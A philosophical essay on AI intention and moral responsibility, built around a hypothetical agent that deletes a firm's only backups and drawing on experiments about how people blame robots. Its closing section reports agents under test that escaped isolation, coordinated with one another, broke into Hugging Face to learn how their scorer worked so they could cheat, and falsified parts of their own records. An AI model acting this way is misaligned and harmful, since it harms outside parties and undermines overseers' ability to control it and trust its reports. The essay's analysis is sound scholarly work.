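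One of Ward and colleagues' examples raises a further difficulty. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The reply changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so under the behavioural definition GPT-4 had intended to give him that knowledge. They suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

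The same thing could easily happen on the server. We might tell the agent that the firm already can't restore its data, to see whether it still deletes the backups. If this alarms the agent and it stops, the behavioural definition implies that it had intended the firm's loss, when it may only have noticed the danger. As a control, we could instead tell the agent that these are the firm's only backups, which mentions the danger without making the loss inevitable. If it stops then too, the inevitability of the loss probably wasn't what changed its behaviour in the first test.

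### Degrees of intention

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a graded score instead of a yes-or-no test. It measures "functional intentionality", meaning behaviour organised like that of someone acting intentionally, whether or not the system is conscious. Evaluators would give a system 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions: purpose, foresight, volition (starting things unprompted), commitment over time, and coherence between means and ends. The average would place the system at one of five levels, and systems at higher levels would need closer human oversight. In the paper's only worked example, a hypothetical system that drafts contracts scores about 3.0, placing it at the second-highest level.

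Chiappetta and Mahari present this as a proposal that still needs validation. Averaging the points is a weakness. A system with 4 points on everything except foresight, where it has none, averages 3.2 and lands on the same level as one with 3 points throughout, even though most of the definitions above require foresight for intention. They also suggest limiting how far a system plans ahead to reduce its foresight. This would lower the score of the agent on the server, but it might also make the agent less likely to realise what deleting the backups would do. The score also describes a system in general, so we can't use it to determine whether the system intended a particular deletion.

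Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), introduces numerical measures of agency and intention (the "intention quotient") for analysing particular cases in which an autonomous system has caused harm. It models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new states with certain probabilities, and examines the harm using counterfactual versions of what happened. A graded measure suits uncertain evidence better than a yes-or-no verdict does. But someone has to specify the possible states and their probabilities, which is much harder for an agent that can run any command on a server than for a simulated car.

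### What the definitions presuppose

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that agents don't simply "have" complete probabilities and utilities, and that maximising expected utility may not be the right decision rule. In the backup case, some of our numbers could change without changing the result, because the agent intends the removal as long as deleting the backups is its best option and takes some effort. But the firm's loss is a side effect only because we assumed that the agent gained nothing from it. A saboteur who valued the loss for its own sake could delete the same files and intend the loss. We can use the definition to work out what an agent intends given its utilities, but we still need evidence of what those utilities are.

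The agent must also have its own causal model. Ashton expected that we could inspect an algorithm to see what it foresaw, but noted that some learning systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts well enough to new tasks for their definition to apply approximately, though they concede that it is unclear how far language models use a causal model in the way the definition requires.

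A causal theorist could accept the main definitions as an account of what an intention is for, but would add that the agent's beliefs and preferences must cause the behaviour in the right way. Comparing utilities cannot guarantee this. For example, deleting the backups might be the option with the highest utility even if the program ran a command that the model had written only as an example of what not to run. The behavioural version is closer to Dennett's view because it depends only on how a system would behave in other circumstances.

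An Anscombean would recognise the order of means and ends in the table, and might welcome the guarantee test as a way to check that the order is real. But Ward and colleagues treat the agent as making a single decision, its choice of policy, whereas Anscombe was interested in an action as it unfolds. The definitions also do not require the agent to have practical knowledge of what it is doing.

A transformative theorist has the least reason to be satisfied with these definitions, because they apply in the same way to a person, a rat and a program that collects coins. She could use them to identify which outcomes an agent's choices depend on, but she would deny that this dependence is the same in a rational being as in a rat. An additive theorist who takes goal-directed control to be the threshold for intentional action could accept the definitions largely unchanged, since guaranteeing an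 outcome is much like making a rat's food unattractive and seeing whether it still presses the lever.

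## How people judge intention and blame when AI systems cause harm

Under most of the formal definitions, the agent on the server did not intend the firm to lose its data, because the loss was only a side effect. Many people would probably disagree if they thought the agent had foreseen the loss. In experiments, psychologists and philosophers have found that people often call a foreseen side effect intentional if it is bad, and some have repeated these experiments with robots and AI agents.

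### The chairman and the environment

In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave a short story to 78 people in a Manhattan park. Half read that a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he cares only about profit, not the environment, and starts the programme. The other half read the same story, except that the programme would help the environment. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the others said he helped it intentionally.

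The same thing happened when Knobe told 42 people about a lieutenant who sends his squad up a hill and doesn't care what happens to them. When the order moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 30% said he did that intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave the men an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the effect was harmful and 1.4 for praise when it was helpful. Knobe suggested that this difference may explain why people were more likely to call the harmful effects intentional.

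Researchers have since found this "Knobe effect" in several languages and populations, although in some cultures it is reversed. The philosopher Alfred Mele had claimed that it is always wrong to call a side effect intentional, but he withdrew the claim in response to Knobe's work. The man who pumps poisoned water for his wages is very similar to the chairman, so most people would probably say that he poisons the household intentionally.

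People seem to mean it when they say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. If they said so only because denying it would sound like excusing him, they should stop once they can blame him in some other way. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, asked 67 people to rank four statements, which covered every combination of intentional or not and blameworthy or not. 52% ranked first the statement that he harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame, while 21% chose the statement that he was to blame but had not harmed it intentionally. A second study, with 250 people, supported the same conclusion, though less clearly.

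Language models can show the same asymmetry when they judge intention. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found no strong Knobe effect in models with only their initial training, but every version with further training rated bad side effects as more intentional than good ones. A firm that asked a language model to judge from the log whether the agent destroyed the data intentionally might therefore get an answer that depended partly on how bad the loss was.

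### A robot that pollutes the groundwater

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether people judge a robot as they would a person or a company. Their 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot "which can make its own decisions". In the story, Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't, and either many people fell ill or rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

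Participants thought it much worse to use the fertiliser knowingly, and whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot made no significant difference to how wrong they thought it was. They also attributed similar knowledge to all three. When the story said that Jarvis knew, they were more inclined to think he wanted to pollute the water, but even then their average answer was below the midpoint of the scale. Blame also depended mainly on knowledge, though participants usually blamed the robot somewhat less than the person or the company.

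The pollution is a foreseen side effect, so a natural question is whether the robot polluted the groundwater intentionally. A preprint by Stuart and Kneer lists this question, but the published version leaves it out. No version of the story had a good side effect either, so the experiment doesn't test whether the Knobe effect extends to robots. Stuart and Kneer do report that in an earlier study by Kneer, people were as willing to attribute an intention to deceive to a robot as to a human, and blamed both to similar degrees for lying.

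The second experiment in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) varied the abilities of a robot called Jarvis. All 347 participants read that Jarvis was aware of a 20% chance that a fertiliser would pollute the groundwater and used the fertiliser anyway. The simplest version of the robot had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more advanced version had those concepts, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced version also had something like emotions.

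Participants were much less willing to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, and they blamed it less. Their judgments of the other two robots did not differ significantly. Kneer and Stuart conclude that people require a robot to understand human minds before they will blame it. But the second robot also differed from the simplest one in its concepts and its ability to converse, so any of these differences could explain the result. A robot with no concept of health can hardly know that it is endangering anyone's health, even if it understands minds.

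Participants thought it about equally wrong for each of the three robots to use the fertiliser. They seem to have been willing to say the simplest robot did something wrong without thinking that it knew the risk or deserved much blame.

### AI agents that choose their own means

These robots are imaginary farm managers. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story much closer to the backup case, in which a user tells an AI system to make money and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. Fifty people in Britain and the United States rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the AI 78 for blame and the user 45. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the outcome, at 68 compared with 38 for the user.

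Carro and Lagnado then varied how much the AI decided for itself, with about 160 new participants in three groups.

| What the AI decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user told it to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The means: the user told it only to make money | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the means | 73 | 49 |

The backup case belongs in the middle row, since the employee asked for disk space and the agent chose to delete the backups. If she had told it to delete them, people would presumably blame her much more than the agent. It seems to matter a great deal whether the AI chose the means, but hardly at all whether it also chose the goal. This fits the point that an employee whose manager sets her goal can still intentionally choose how to achieve it.

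Carro and Lagnado infer from the pattern of answers that people look for whoever acted knowingly, purposefully and without outside constraint, though participants did not rate intention directly. In the first study, 26% of participants' explanations of their answers mentioned intent or foresight, and 20% mentioned autonomy.

In another study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. People judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. So an AI may get more blame than the user who instructed it, but less than a person would in its place.

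They also divided the AI into a language model and an agentic component, and people judged the agentic component to be more of a cause. Ordinary judgement therefore gives little support to the claim that the model itself deleted the backups, though it is doubtful that most people have a settled view about how such systems divide into parts.

### Whether blaming the AI lets people off

In Carro and Lagnado's table, the user's blame falls from 87 to 50 when the AI chooses the means. But the user has also done something much less bad, asking for money rather than a bank robbery, so the drop doesn't show that 37 points of blame moved to the AI. Adding the developer to the story gives better evidence because it left the user's conduct unchanged. People then judged the user to be less of a cause, but did not judge the AI to be less of one.

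Participants in Kneer and Stuart's study judged the company that owned the potato fields less reckless, and its use of the robot less wrong, if the robot was one of the more capable ones. They also tended to blame the company less, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Kneer and Stuart take these results to suggest that people transfer blame from the company to the robot. Participants may instead have been judging the company by its own conduct, since putting a robot in charge of fertiliser is more careless if the robot has no concept of pollution.

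Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, designed a more direct test. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases of unintended harm involving AI, one of them about lost data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself, and 36% gave some to the AI. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

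Nguyen and colleagues found that in 27% to 73% of cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the calculation, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the user or even the victim rather than to the company that deployed it. That range is too wide to say how common the shift is. The shares in their study also had to add up to 100%, so blaming the AI necessarily left less for everyone else, whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants could give the AI and the user 100 each.

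People may blame an AI system and still expect someone else to put things right. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a study by Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines, and expected developers to pay more. Stuart and Kneer credit Lima's group with the idea of a "punishment gap", in which it seems that someone should be punished but nobody can properly be punished. People's desire to punish an AI would not show that it can be punished.

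Surprisingly, participants in *Guilty Artificial Minds* blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when nobody fell ill. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when people are harmed, participants want to find a human who can answer for it, and so are more reluctant to blame a robot. The finding needs replicating, since it was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not quite significant when it didn't.

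### Whether people mean it literally

Someone who says that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes may be taking the intentional stance only because it is a convenient way to predict the car's behaviour. Participants who say that a robot "knew" about the pollution may be doing the same.

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people are speaking figuratively when they say that a robot knows something. They showed participants four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in scare quotes), that he had information that he would, and that he was aware that he would. If people were speaking figuratively, they should have preferred the scare quotes or the statement about information for the robot but not for the human. Stuart and Kneer found no significant difference of this kind and concluded that people literally attribute knowledge to robots.

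This is some evidence against the figurative reading, but participants rated each statement separately and could agree with all four. Anyone who thinks Jarvis knew about the pollution should also agree that he had information about it. A ranking task like the one about the chairman would be a better test because it would make people choose between the statements. The story also told half the participants that Jarvis knew, so they may have been repeating what they had read. Answers about the simplest robot in the other experiment suggest that people don't always do this, because participants were reluctant to say the robot knew about the risk although the story described it as aware of it.

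Stuart and Kneer also describe a study by Banks in which people attributed mental states equally to robots and humans that behaved alike. But when Banks asked directly whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60% said no. Some of them may have been speaking figuratively about its mental states, and others may not have noticed that their answers were hard to reconcile.

### From common judgements to the truth

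Even if everyone sincerely believed that the agent deleted the backups intentionally, this would not prove that it did. Stuart and Kneer make the same point about blame. People can be wrong about what happens inside a machine, and most participants in these experiments had no special knowledge of how AI systems work.

The experiments also tell participants things that philosophers dispute, such as that the robot knew about the pollution or that the AI decided to hack the banks. We can learn from their answers whether people would blame an AI that knew what it was doing, but not whether any AI does know. The answers are better evidence about the ordinary concept of intentional action. If most people call the chairman's harm intentional, a philosopher who says that side effects are never intentional needs to explain why ordinary usage is mistaken, or admit to using the word in a different sense.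 Knobe himself said, however, that ordinary language does not finally settle the question.

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, would object to the distinction between being an agent and being treated as one. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people give one another in particular social settings, rather than a property of an individual. They also warn that companies may gain from persuading the public that AI systems are agents, because this could shift blame from the companies to the systems.

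The warning seems right, but it is hard to combine with the theory. If being an agent were just a matter of being treated as one, a successful advertising campaign could turn a product into an agent, and the public would not be mistaken in blaming it. Timaite and Castelle could say that blaming the product would be a moral or political mistake, since it lets companies escape accountability. That is a reason not to treat AI systems as agents, but it doesn't settle whether they act intentionally.

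### Kelley on what the concept is for

Kelley (2026), in *The Normative Function of Intentional Action*, argues that the concept of intentional action gives us a quick way to pick out behaviour worth evaluating. We see and hear about far more behaviour than we could evaluate, and working out what most deserves evaluation would take too long and require facts we seldom have, such as what a remark led to weeks later. But we can usually tell at a glance what someone is doing intentionally. Such behaviour is worth evaluating because criticism can change it and because we can learn from it what the person is like.

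Kelley uses this to explain the Knobe effect. Normally we ignore the moral context of an action because learning it takes effort. But in the story about the chairman, we learn at once that he harmed the environment, so we see that his action deserves evaluation and call it intentional. This happens only when someone has an intermediate degree of control. Forgetting a partner's birthday may also deserve criticism, but nobody calls it intentional, because the person had no control of the relevant kind.

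Kelley thinks people hesitate to call animals' behaviour intentional partly because they seldom need to evaluate it. Kelley does not discuss AI, but people have much more need to evaluate the behaviour of an AI agent that can delete a firm's data. This suggests that they will call an AI agent's behaviour intentional more readily than the agent's control over it would justify.

People could still be wrong to say that the agent acted intentionally. If a fault in the surrounding program had caused the deletion, the firm would have urgent reasons to investigate, but the agent would not have deleted the backups intentionally, just as people do not forget birthdays intentionally. If the agent chose to delete the backups as a means to an end and checked the result, it had at least some control. On Kelley's view, how much control intentional action requires depends partly on what we need the concept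 for. Some of the disagreement about the backup case may therefore be about how much control is enough, which learning more about the agent would not settle.

The concept of intentional action might also be less useful for machines than for people. Criticising an employee for deleting the backups may change what she does next time, whereas criticising an AI agent may change what it does during the rest of the task but usually not in later runs. Calling the deletion intentional might draw our attention to a run that has already ended, when it would be more useful to evaluate the firm's decision to let the agent delete backups.

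## From intentional action to moral responsibility

Whether or not the agent on the server deleted the backups intentionally, we still have to ask who is to blame for the firm's loss. The answer depends on whether moral responsibility requires intentional action, and on what else it requires.

### Purpose without blame, and blame without purpose

A bear that steals food from campers acts purposefully, but nobody thinks it deserves moral blame. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, use this example to show that not every agent is a moral agent, meaning one that has moral duties and can be at fault for breaking them. The three-year-old who hides her brother's shoe is a less clear case. Her parents may tell her off, but mainly to teach her, and it would be odd for them to hold it against her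 a year later.

People can also deserve blame for things they didn't do intentionally. The philosopher George Sher describes a woman, Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute at the school distracts her for hours, and she comes back to find the dog unconscious. Most people would blame her, even though she didn't intend to harm the dog and never thought of the danger.

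Philosophers disagree about why Alessandra is to blame for forgetting the dog. Some trace the blame back to an earlier choice. This works for a drunk driver, who chose to drink before driving, but Alessandra had left the dog in the car many times without trouble. Others say that forgetting the dog shows how little she cares about it, but people sometimes forget things they care about a great deal. Sher holds that she fell short of a standard that applied to her, because of traits that make her the person she is. All these explanations assume that we can reasonably expect her to remember the dog.

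Suppose the AI agent never considered whether the backups were the firm's only copies. We could call it negligent only if it ought to have checked, where "ought" means more than that it failed to work properly. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire ought to have gone off, but we don't blame the alarm. The employee is a more obvious candidate for negligence if she gave the agent access to the only backups without thinking about what it might do.

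### Control, knowledge and responsiveness to reasons

Since Aristotle, most philosophers have held that people are responsible only for what they control and do knowingly, except that they can be responsible for what they do in ignorance if the ignorance is their own fault. Aristotle excused someone carried off by the wind, and someone who kills a man with a drink meant to save his life.

Blame depends partly on whether an agent knew, or could have known, the facts that made its action harmful. This differs from Anscombe's practical knowledge, which is an agent's knowledge of what it is doing and why. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle knows that she is giving an injection and why, but she is not to blame because she had no way of knowing that the label was wrong. An AI agent could likewise know that it was deleting the backups without knowing that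 anyone needed them.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person's control over her action depends on whether the process that led to it can recognise reasons to act differently, including moral ones, and act on them. A woman with a severe compulsion to wash her hands may see that she is missing her train and still be unable to stop. A dog may stop chewing a shoe when its owner shouts, but not because the shoe belongs to someone else. Fischer and Ravizza also require that a person has come to see herself as a fair target for others' praise and blame.

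Christian List and Philip Pettit give similar conditions for responsibility, which Dai (2024) applies to AI in *Beyond Personhood*. The agent must face a choice that matters morally, have the ability and evidence to judge the options, and control which one it takes. Dai doubts that language models meet the control condition, because a system may represent complex moral judgements without being able to act on them.

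We could test this by asking the agent whether it is acceptable to delete a firm's only backups without permission, and then giving it the task in a separate run. If it says no and then deletes them, knowing what they are, its moral judgement isn't controlling what it does. If it stops to ask the employee, it has at least some of the responsiveness that Fischer and Ravizza require.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

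Suppose a man reads his flatmate's diary. She may think worse of him because reading it shows that he is nosy. Philosophers call this attributability, meaning that the action expresses something about who he is or what he values. She may also ask him to justify what he did, which makes sense only if he is answerable for it. She may also resent him, demand an apology or tell him to move out. These responses treat him as accountable, because they hold him to a demand he has failed to meet.

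Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability in 1996, and David Shoemaker later argued that answerability is different from both. In one of Shoemaker's examples, a mother goes on loving a son who has done terrible things, although she thinks she has no good reason to. Her love is attributable to her because it expresses who she is, but she is not answerable for it because it would be pointless to ask her to justify it. Shoemaker also argues that a psychopath may be able to explain his reasons for hurting someone and still not be fully accountable, because he cannot see why that person's interests should matter to him.

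An AI agent might be responsible in one of these ways and not in others. If it regularly takes the quickest option whatever the risk, we could attribute a kind of recklessness to it. But the fact that it will reply when we ask why it deleted the backups doesn't show that it is answerable, because an engineer can ask for an explanation of a fault without expecting anyone to defend the fault.

It is even harder to hold an AI system accountable. An apology from a run of the model that ends a moment later would mean little, and retraining the model would change a system that other customers are using. Engineers who retrained it would be correcting it as they would a fault, which is not necessarily the same as holding it accountable.

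### How each account of action bears on blame

An additive theorist can explain intentional action without mentioning morality, and treat the capacities needed for responsibility as additional ones that an agent may have to different degrees. We already treat children this way. A ten-year-old understands why she shouldn't hit her brother, but perhaps not why she shouldn't tell a stranger that the house will be empty next week. If she does both, her parents blame her only for hitting him. On this view, an AI agent could delete the backups intentionally and still be as blameless as the bear. It could also be responsible for some kinds of harm and not for others.

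In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish dispositions, such as the fragility of glass, from abilities, which an agent develops through practice and feedback. They argue that systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, can have abilities. But these abilities don't fit neatly into the human categories of habit and skill, and Kasirzadeh and McGeer connect responsibility with skill. They therefore ask whether such systems might be responsible agents only in some contexts and for some purposes.

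However, more capacity does not always mean more blame. A system that plans very well but has no grasp of moral reasons is not to blame at all for the harm it does.

A transformative theorist can't separate action from responsibility so easily. On her view, people act from a standpoint from which they can defend or give up their reasons, so being answerable is part of acting as a person does. If the AI agent has such a standpoint, it deleted the backups intentionally and we can fittingly ask it to justify doing so. Otherwise, it didn't act as a person does and has nothing to answer for.

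This connection has two limits. First, people are answerable for more than their intentional actions. Alessandra has to answer for forgetting the dog, though she didn't forget it intentionally. Second, an agent can be answerable without being accountable. A transformative theorist could think that the agent must justify the deletion and still doubt that it makes sense to punish the agent or demand compensation from it.

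A structural theorist can accept that an agent acted intentionally without settling whether it is responsible. We can work out from the order of means and ends what the agent would have to justify if it were answerable, but not whether it is answerable. Someone who reads Anscombe as also requiring the faculty of reason for intentional action will hold a view closer to the transformative theorist's.

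Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formal definitions also separate intention from blame. But we could calculate their blameworthiness score for a rat, so the score doesn't establish whether an agent can deserve blame at all.

### List's three conditions for free will

Free will might seem to be what an AI agent obviously lacks. Christian List disagrees in *Can AI systems have free will?*, where he gives three conditions that he thinks some AI systems could meet:

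- **Intentional agency.** The system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

To decide whether a system meets the conditions for free will, List asks whether we explain its behaviour better by treating it as an agent that makes choices. A thermostat fails this test because a simpler explanation works just as well. A chess program also fails if we can describe it as following a rule that takes each position to the next move. If a system is so complex that we can't practically explain it without mentioning its goals and options, we have good reason to say it has free will.

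The second condition seems to exclude any computer whose present state fully determines what it does next. List replies that we can describe the same system at different levels. A complete description of its circuits may allow only one next step. But "an agent that needs disk space and has found both logs and backups" fits many states of the circuits, some of which lead to deleting the logs and others to deleting the backups, so both options are open at the level at which we talk about choices. A sceptic's objection that they only look open because we have left out the details applies equally to people and their neurons, so it doesn't show that machines in particular lack free will.

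Causal control requires that the agent would not have deleted the backups without intending to, and that it would also have deleted them in similar circumstances if it had intended to. This rules out the deviant case of a command that the model wrote only as an example.

The conditions are less effective at excluding manipulation. If someone brainwashes a man into wanting to burn down a barn, his desire may still control what he does, and he may have other options. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, because developers impose values on the systems through training. But everyone gets values from somewhere, so responsibility seems to depend on whether someone can later question them, which Formosa and colleagues think current systems cannot do.

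List thinks responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will, and other animals arguably lack that capacity. So even if the AI agent met all three conditions for free will, it might be no more blameworthy than the bear.

### Keshet's argument from commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not fit subjects of moral responsibility:

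1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, in which an agent's actions express commitments that it can endorse, revise and answer for.
2. This requires intrinsic intentionality, meaning states that are about something for the agent itself, and an ability to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard their actions as their own.
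5. Therefore, they are not fit subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the first premise by contrasting a man who deliberately deceives someone with a man who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure. Only the deception expresses a commitment to a course of action. But Alessandra is to blame for forgetting, even though her forgetting didn't express a commitment either. Keshet could answer that responsibility requires the capacity for commitments, but that a blameworthy act need not express one. That seems right, and his conclusion would still follow, because he denies that language models have this capacity.

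The fourth premise is more doubtful. Keshet defends it partly by arguing that any meaning in a model's states comes from the people who interpret them. He also argues that although the same prompt can lead to different answers, this is because the software draws each token at random, which is not a choice.

Keshet is right about this, but it is little reason to think that models cannot choose. Developers can remove the randomness by having the software always take the most probable token, and we would still have to ask whether the agent chose to delete the backups. List also denies that free will depends on unpredictability, yet he thinks AI systems could have free will.

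Keshet also describes training as learning to predict text that people have written, and says that sampling plays no part in it. That is true only of the first stage. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own attempts at a task. Learning from rewards doesn't show that a model has commitments, since rats can do it too. But Keshet's description leaves out part of the training, so Keshet can't conclude from it that a model only reproduces patterns in human writing.

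A more general problem is that a process can be statistical at one level and still involve weighing reasons at another. Keshet's example is a model that writes several explanations and picks the most common one, without treating them as competing reasons. This describes that method well, but it is less convincing as a description of an agent that finds that a folder contains backups, gives up its plan to delete the folder and explains why.

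He considers the functionalist view that a state is a belief or an intention because of the role it plays in a system. He replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists care about how the states inside a system interact, and two systems could produce the same outputs even if their internal states interact differently. His reply is therefore stronger against someone who judges only by behaviour.

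His best evidence is that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, defend breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. A system that does this seems to have no settled view about promises. It could still keep a commitment throughout a single task, which the tests based on Rousse's requirements would detect. So whether models lack commitments is partly an empirical question that facts about their architecture don't settle.

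Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with the designers, deployers, users and institutions. This doesn't follow from his premises, which at most show that the model isn't responsible. Whether anyone else is responsible depends on what they did and what they could have known.

### Whether responsibility requires feeling

In *Moral zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz offers a different reason for denying that AI systems are responsible. She imagines a being that behaves as we do but feels nothing. In her view, such a being could not understand what it means to hurt someone, because understanding pain requires having felt it. It also could not value anything. It might have a list of values with a number beside each, but nothing on the list would matter to it, so it could not act for moral reasons. She thinks the same is true of algorithms.

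The argument is persuasive for some kinds of moral understanding. Someone who had never suffered would probably miss much of why cruelty is wrong. But many wrongs don't depend on pain. A system that had never felt anything could understand that the firm relied on its backups, that nobody had agreed to lose them and that the loss would ruin years of work. Véliz would say that the system still had no reason of its own to care. Her argument therefore depends more on whether anything can matter to a being that doesn't feel than on what a system can understand.

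In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness. Semler thinks AI systems could be moral agents in principle, but that existing ones can't act intentionally, because they lack mental states, and have only a minimal level of the moral competence required. Experimental evidence that a system revises its plans for moral reasons would count against Semler's verdict on current systems, but not against Véliz's.

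Semler also distinguishes between being able to do wrong and being responsible for it. If Tommy destroys Marvin's house, what we say about it depends on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. The wind can't do wrong, but Semler thinks some agents might be able to do wrong without being fit subjects of praise or blame. Participants in Kneer and Stuart's study may have thought about the simplest robot in a similar way.

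### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because they can predict and control what it does. But if a machine changes its behaviour as it learns, nobody may be able to predict what it will do, and then it seems unfair to blame anyone for the result.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined a weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they couldn't have predicted every decision it would make. The commanding officer sent it out but didn't choose the target. The weapon did, but Sparrow thought we can't hold it responsible, because nothing we did to it would count as punishment. He concluded that using such weapons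 would be wrong.

One reply is that the people involved remain answerable because they decided to use the machine. Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, thinks we should see robots as collaborating with humans who start, supervise and manage what the robots do. A firm that lets an AI agent delete files is answerable for the loss of its backups if it could have known that the agent might delete something important and could have kept a copy elsewhere. It need not have predicted that the agent would choose the backups.

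This reply seems right in many cases, but the fault we find may be small compared with the harm. Forgetting to restrict an agent's permissions is a minor lapse, but the resulting loss could bankrupt the firm. We accept similar mismatches elsewhere. A driver who glances at his phone is careless whether or not a child runs into the road, but people blame him much more if he hits one. If everyone took reasonable care, though, there may be nobody to blame.

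Others think a gap can be harmless or even welcome. When lightning destroys a server, nobody is to blame, and the firm can still rebuild it and claim on its insurance. John Danaher argues that some decisions are tragic whatever is chosen, and that handing them to machines could spare people the burden of having made them. His argument may hold for a hospital with too few beds, but it is much less attractive when a company could have prevented the harm and finds it convenient that nobody is to blame.

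How serious the gap is also depends on which account of action is right. If the agent on the server didn't act and nobody was careless, the loss was an accident, and we don't usually need someone to blame for an accident. If the agent acted intentionally and wrongly but can't be responsible, as an additive theorist might say, there is a real gap. If it has the standpoint that a transformative theorist requires, it is answerable for the deletion, and any gap is about who should be punished or pay.

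### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them hacking tasks and had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. No human had told them to attack Hugging Face.

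In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would help them pass the test, and suggested that they hadn't known they were hacking. But in August METR, which evaluates AI models, found that the attack seemed "primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible and wanted a way to get a passing score anyway. METR also found that they realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they tended to help their "peers".

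If METR is right, breaking into Hugging Face was a means of learning about the scorer, not a side effect. That makes the agents more like the man who pumps poisoned water as part of a plot than the man who pumps it for his wages, although the agents had no wish to harm anyone.

How much weight we can put on this depends on the evidence. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR itself calls "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under study had falsified part of the record of what they did, though METR saw only small-scale cases. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions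 is missing except where the report notes it.

An agent's written reasoning may also fail to match what drives its behaviour, but in this incident it sometimes fitted what the agents did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that called the attack "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Another hesitated because it thought it should not harm a real company, then carried on when a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it a deadline. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, both seem to have recognised a moral reason, but only one acted on it. People also drop their objections when a colleague tells them to go ahead, and we don't conclude that they can't respond to reasons. Véliz and Keshet would say that the agents only produced words that state a moral reason, but anyone who thinks that AI agents never respond to moral reasons still needs to explain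 why some of them refused.

It is easier to say who accepted responsibility. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had driven the incident. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In August, OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". It acknowledged that training had reinforced some of the cheating behind the attack, and that it had not monitored the models' reasoning during these tests. It estimated that such monitoring, had it been in place, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

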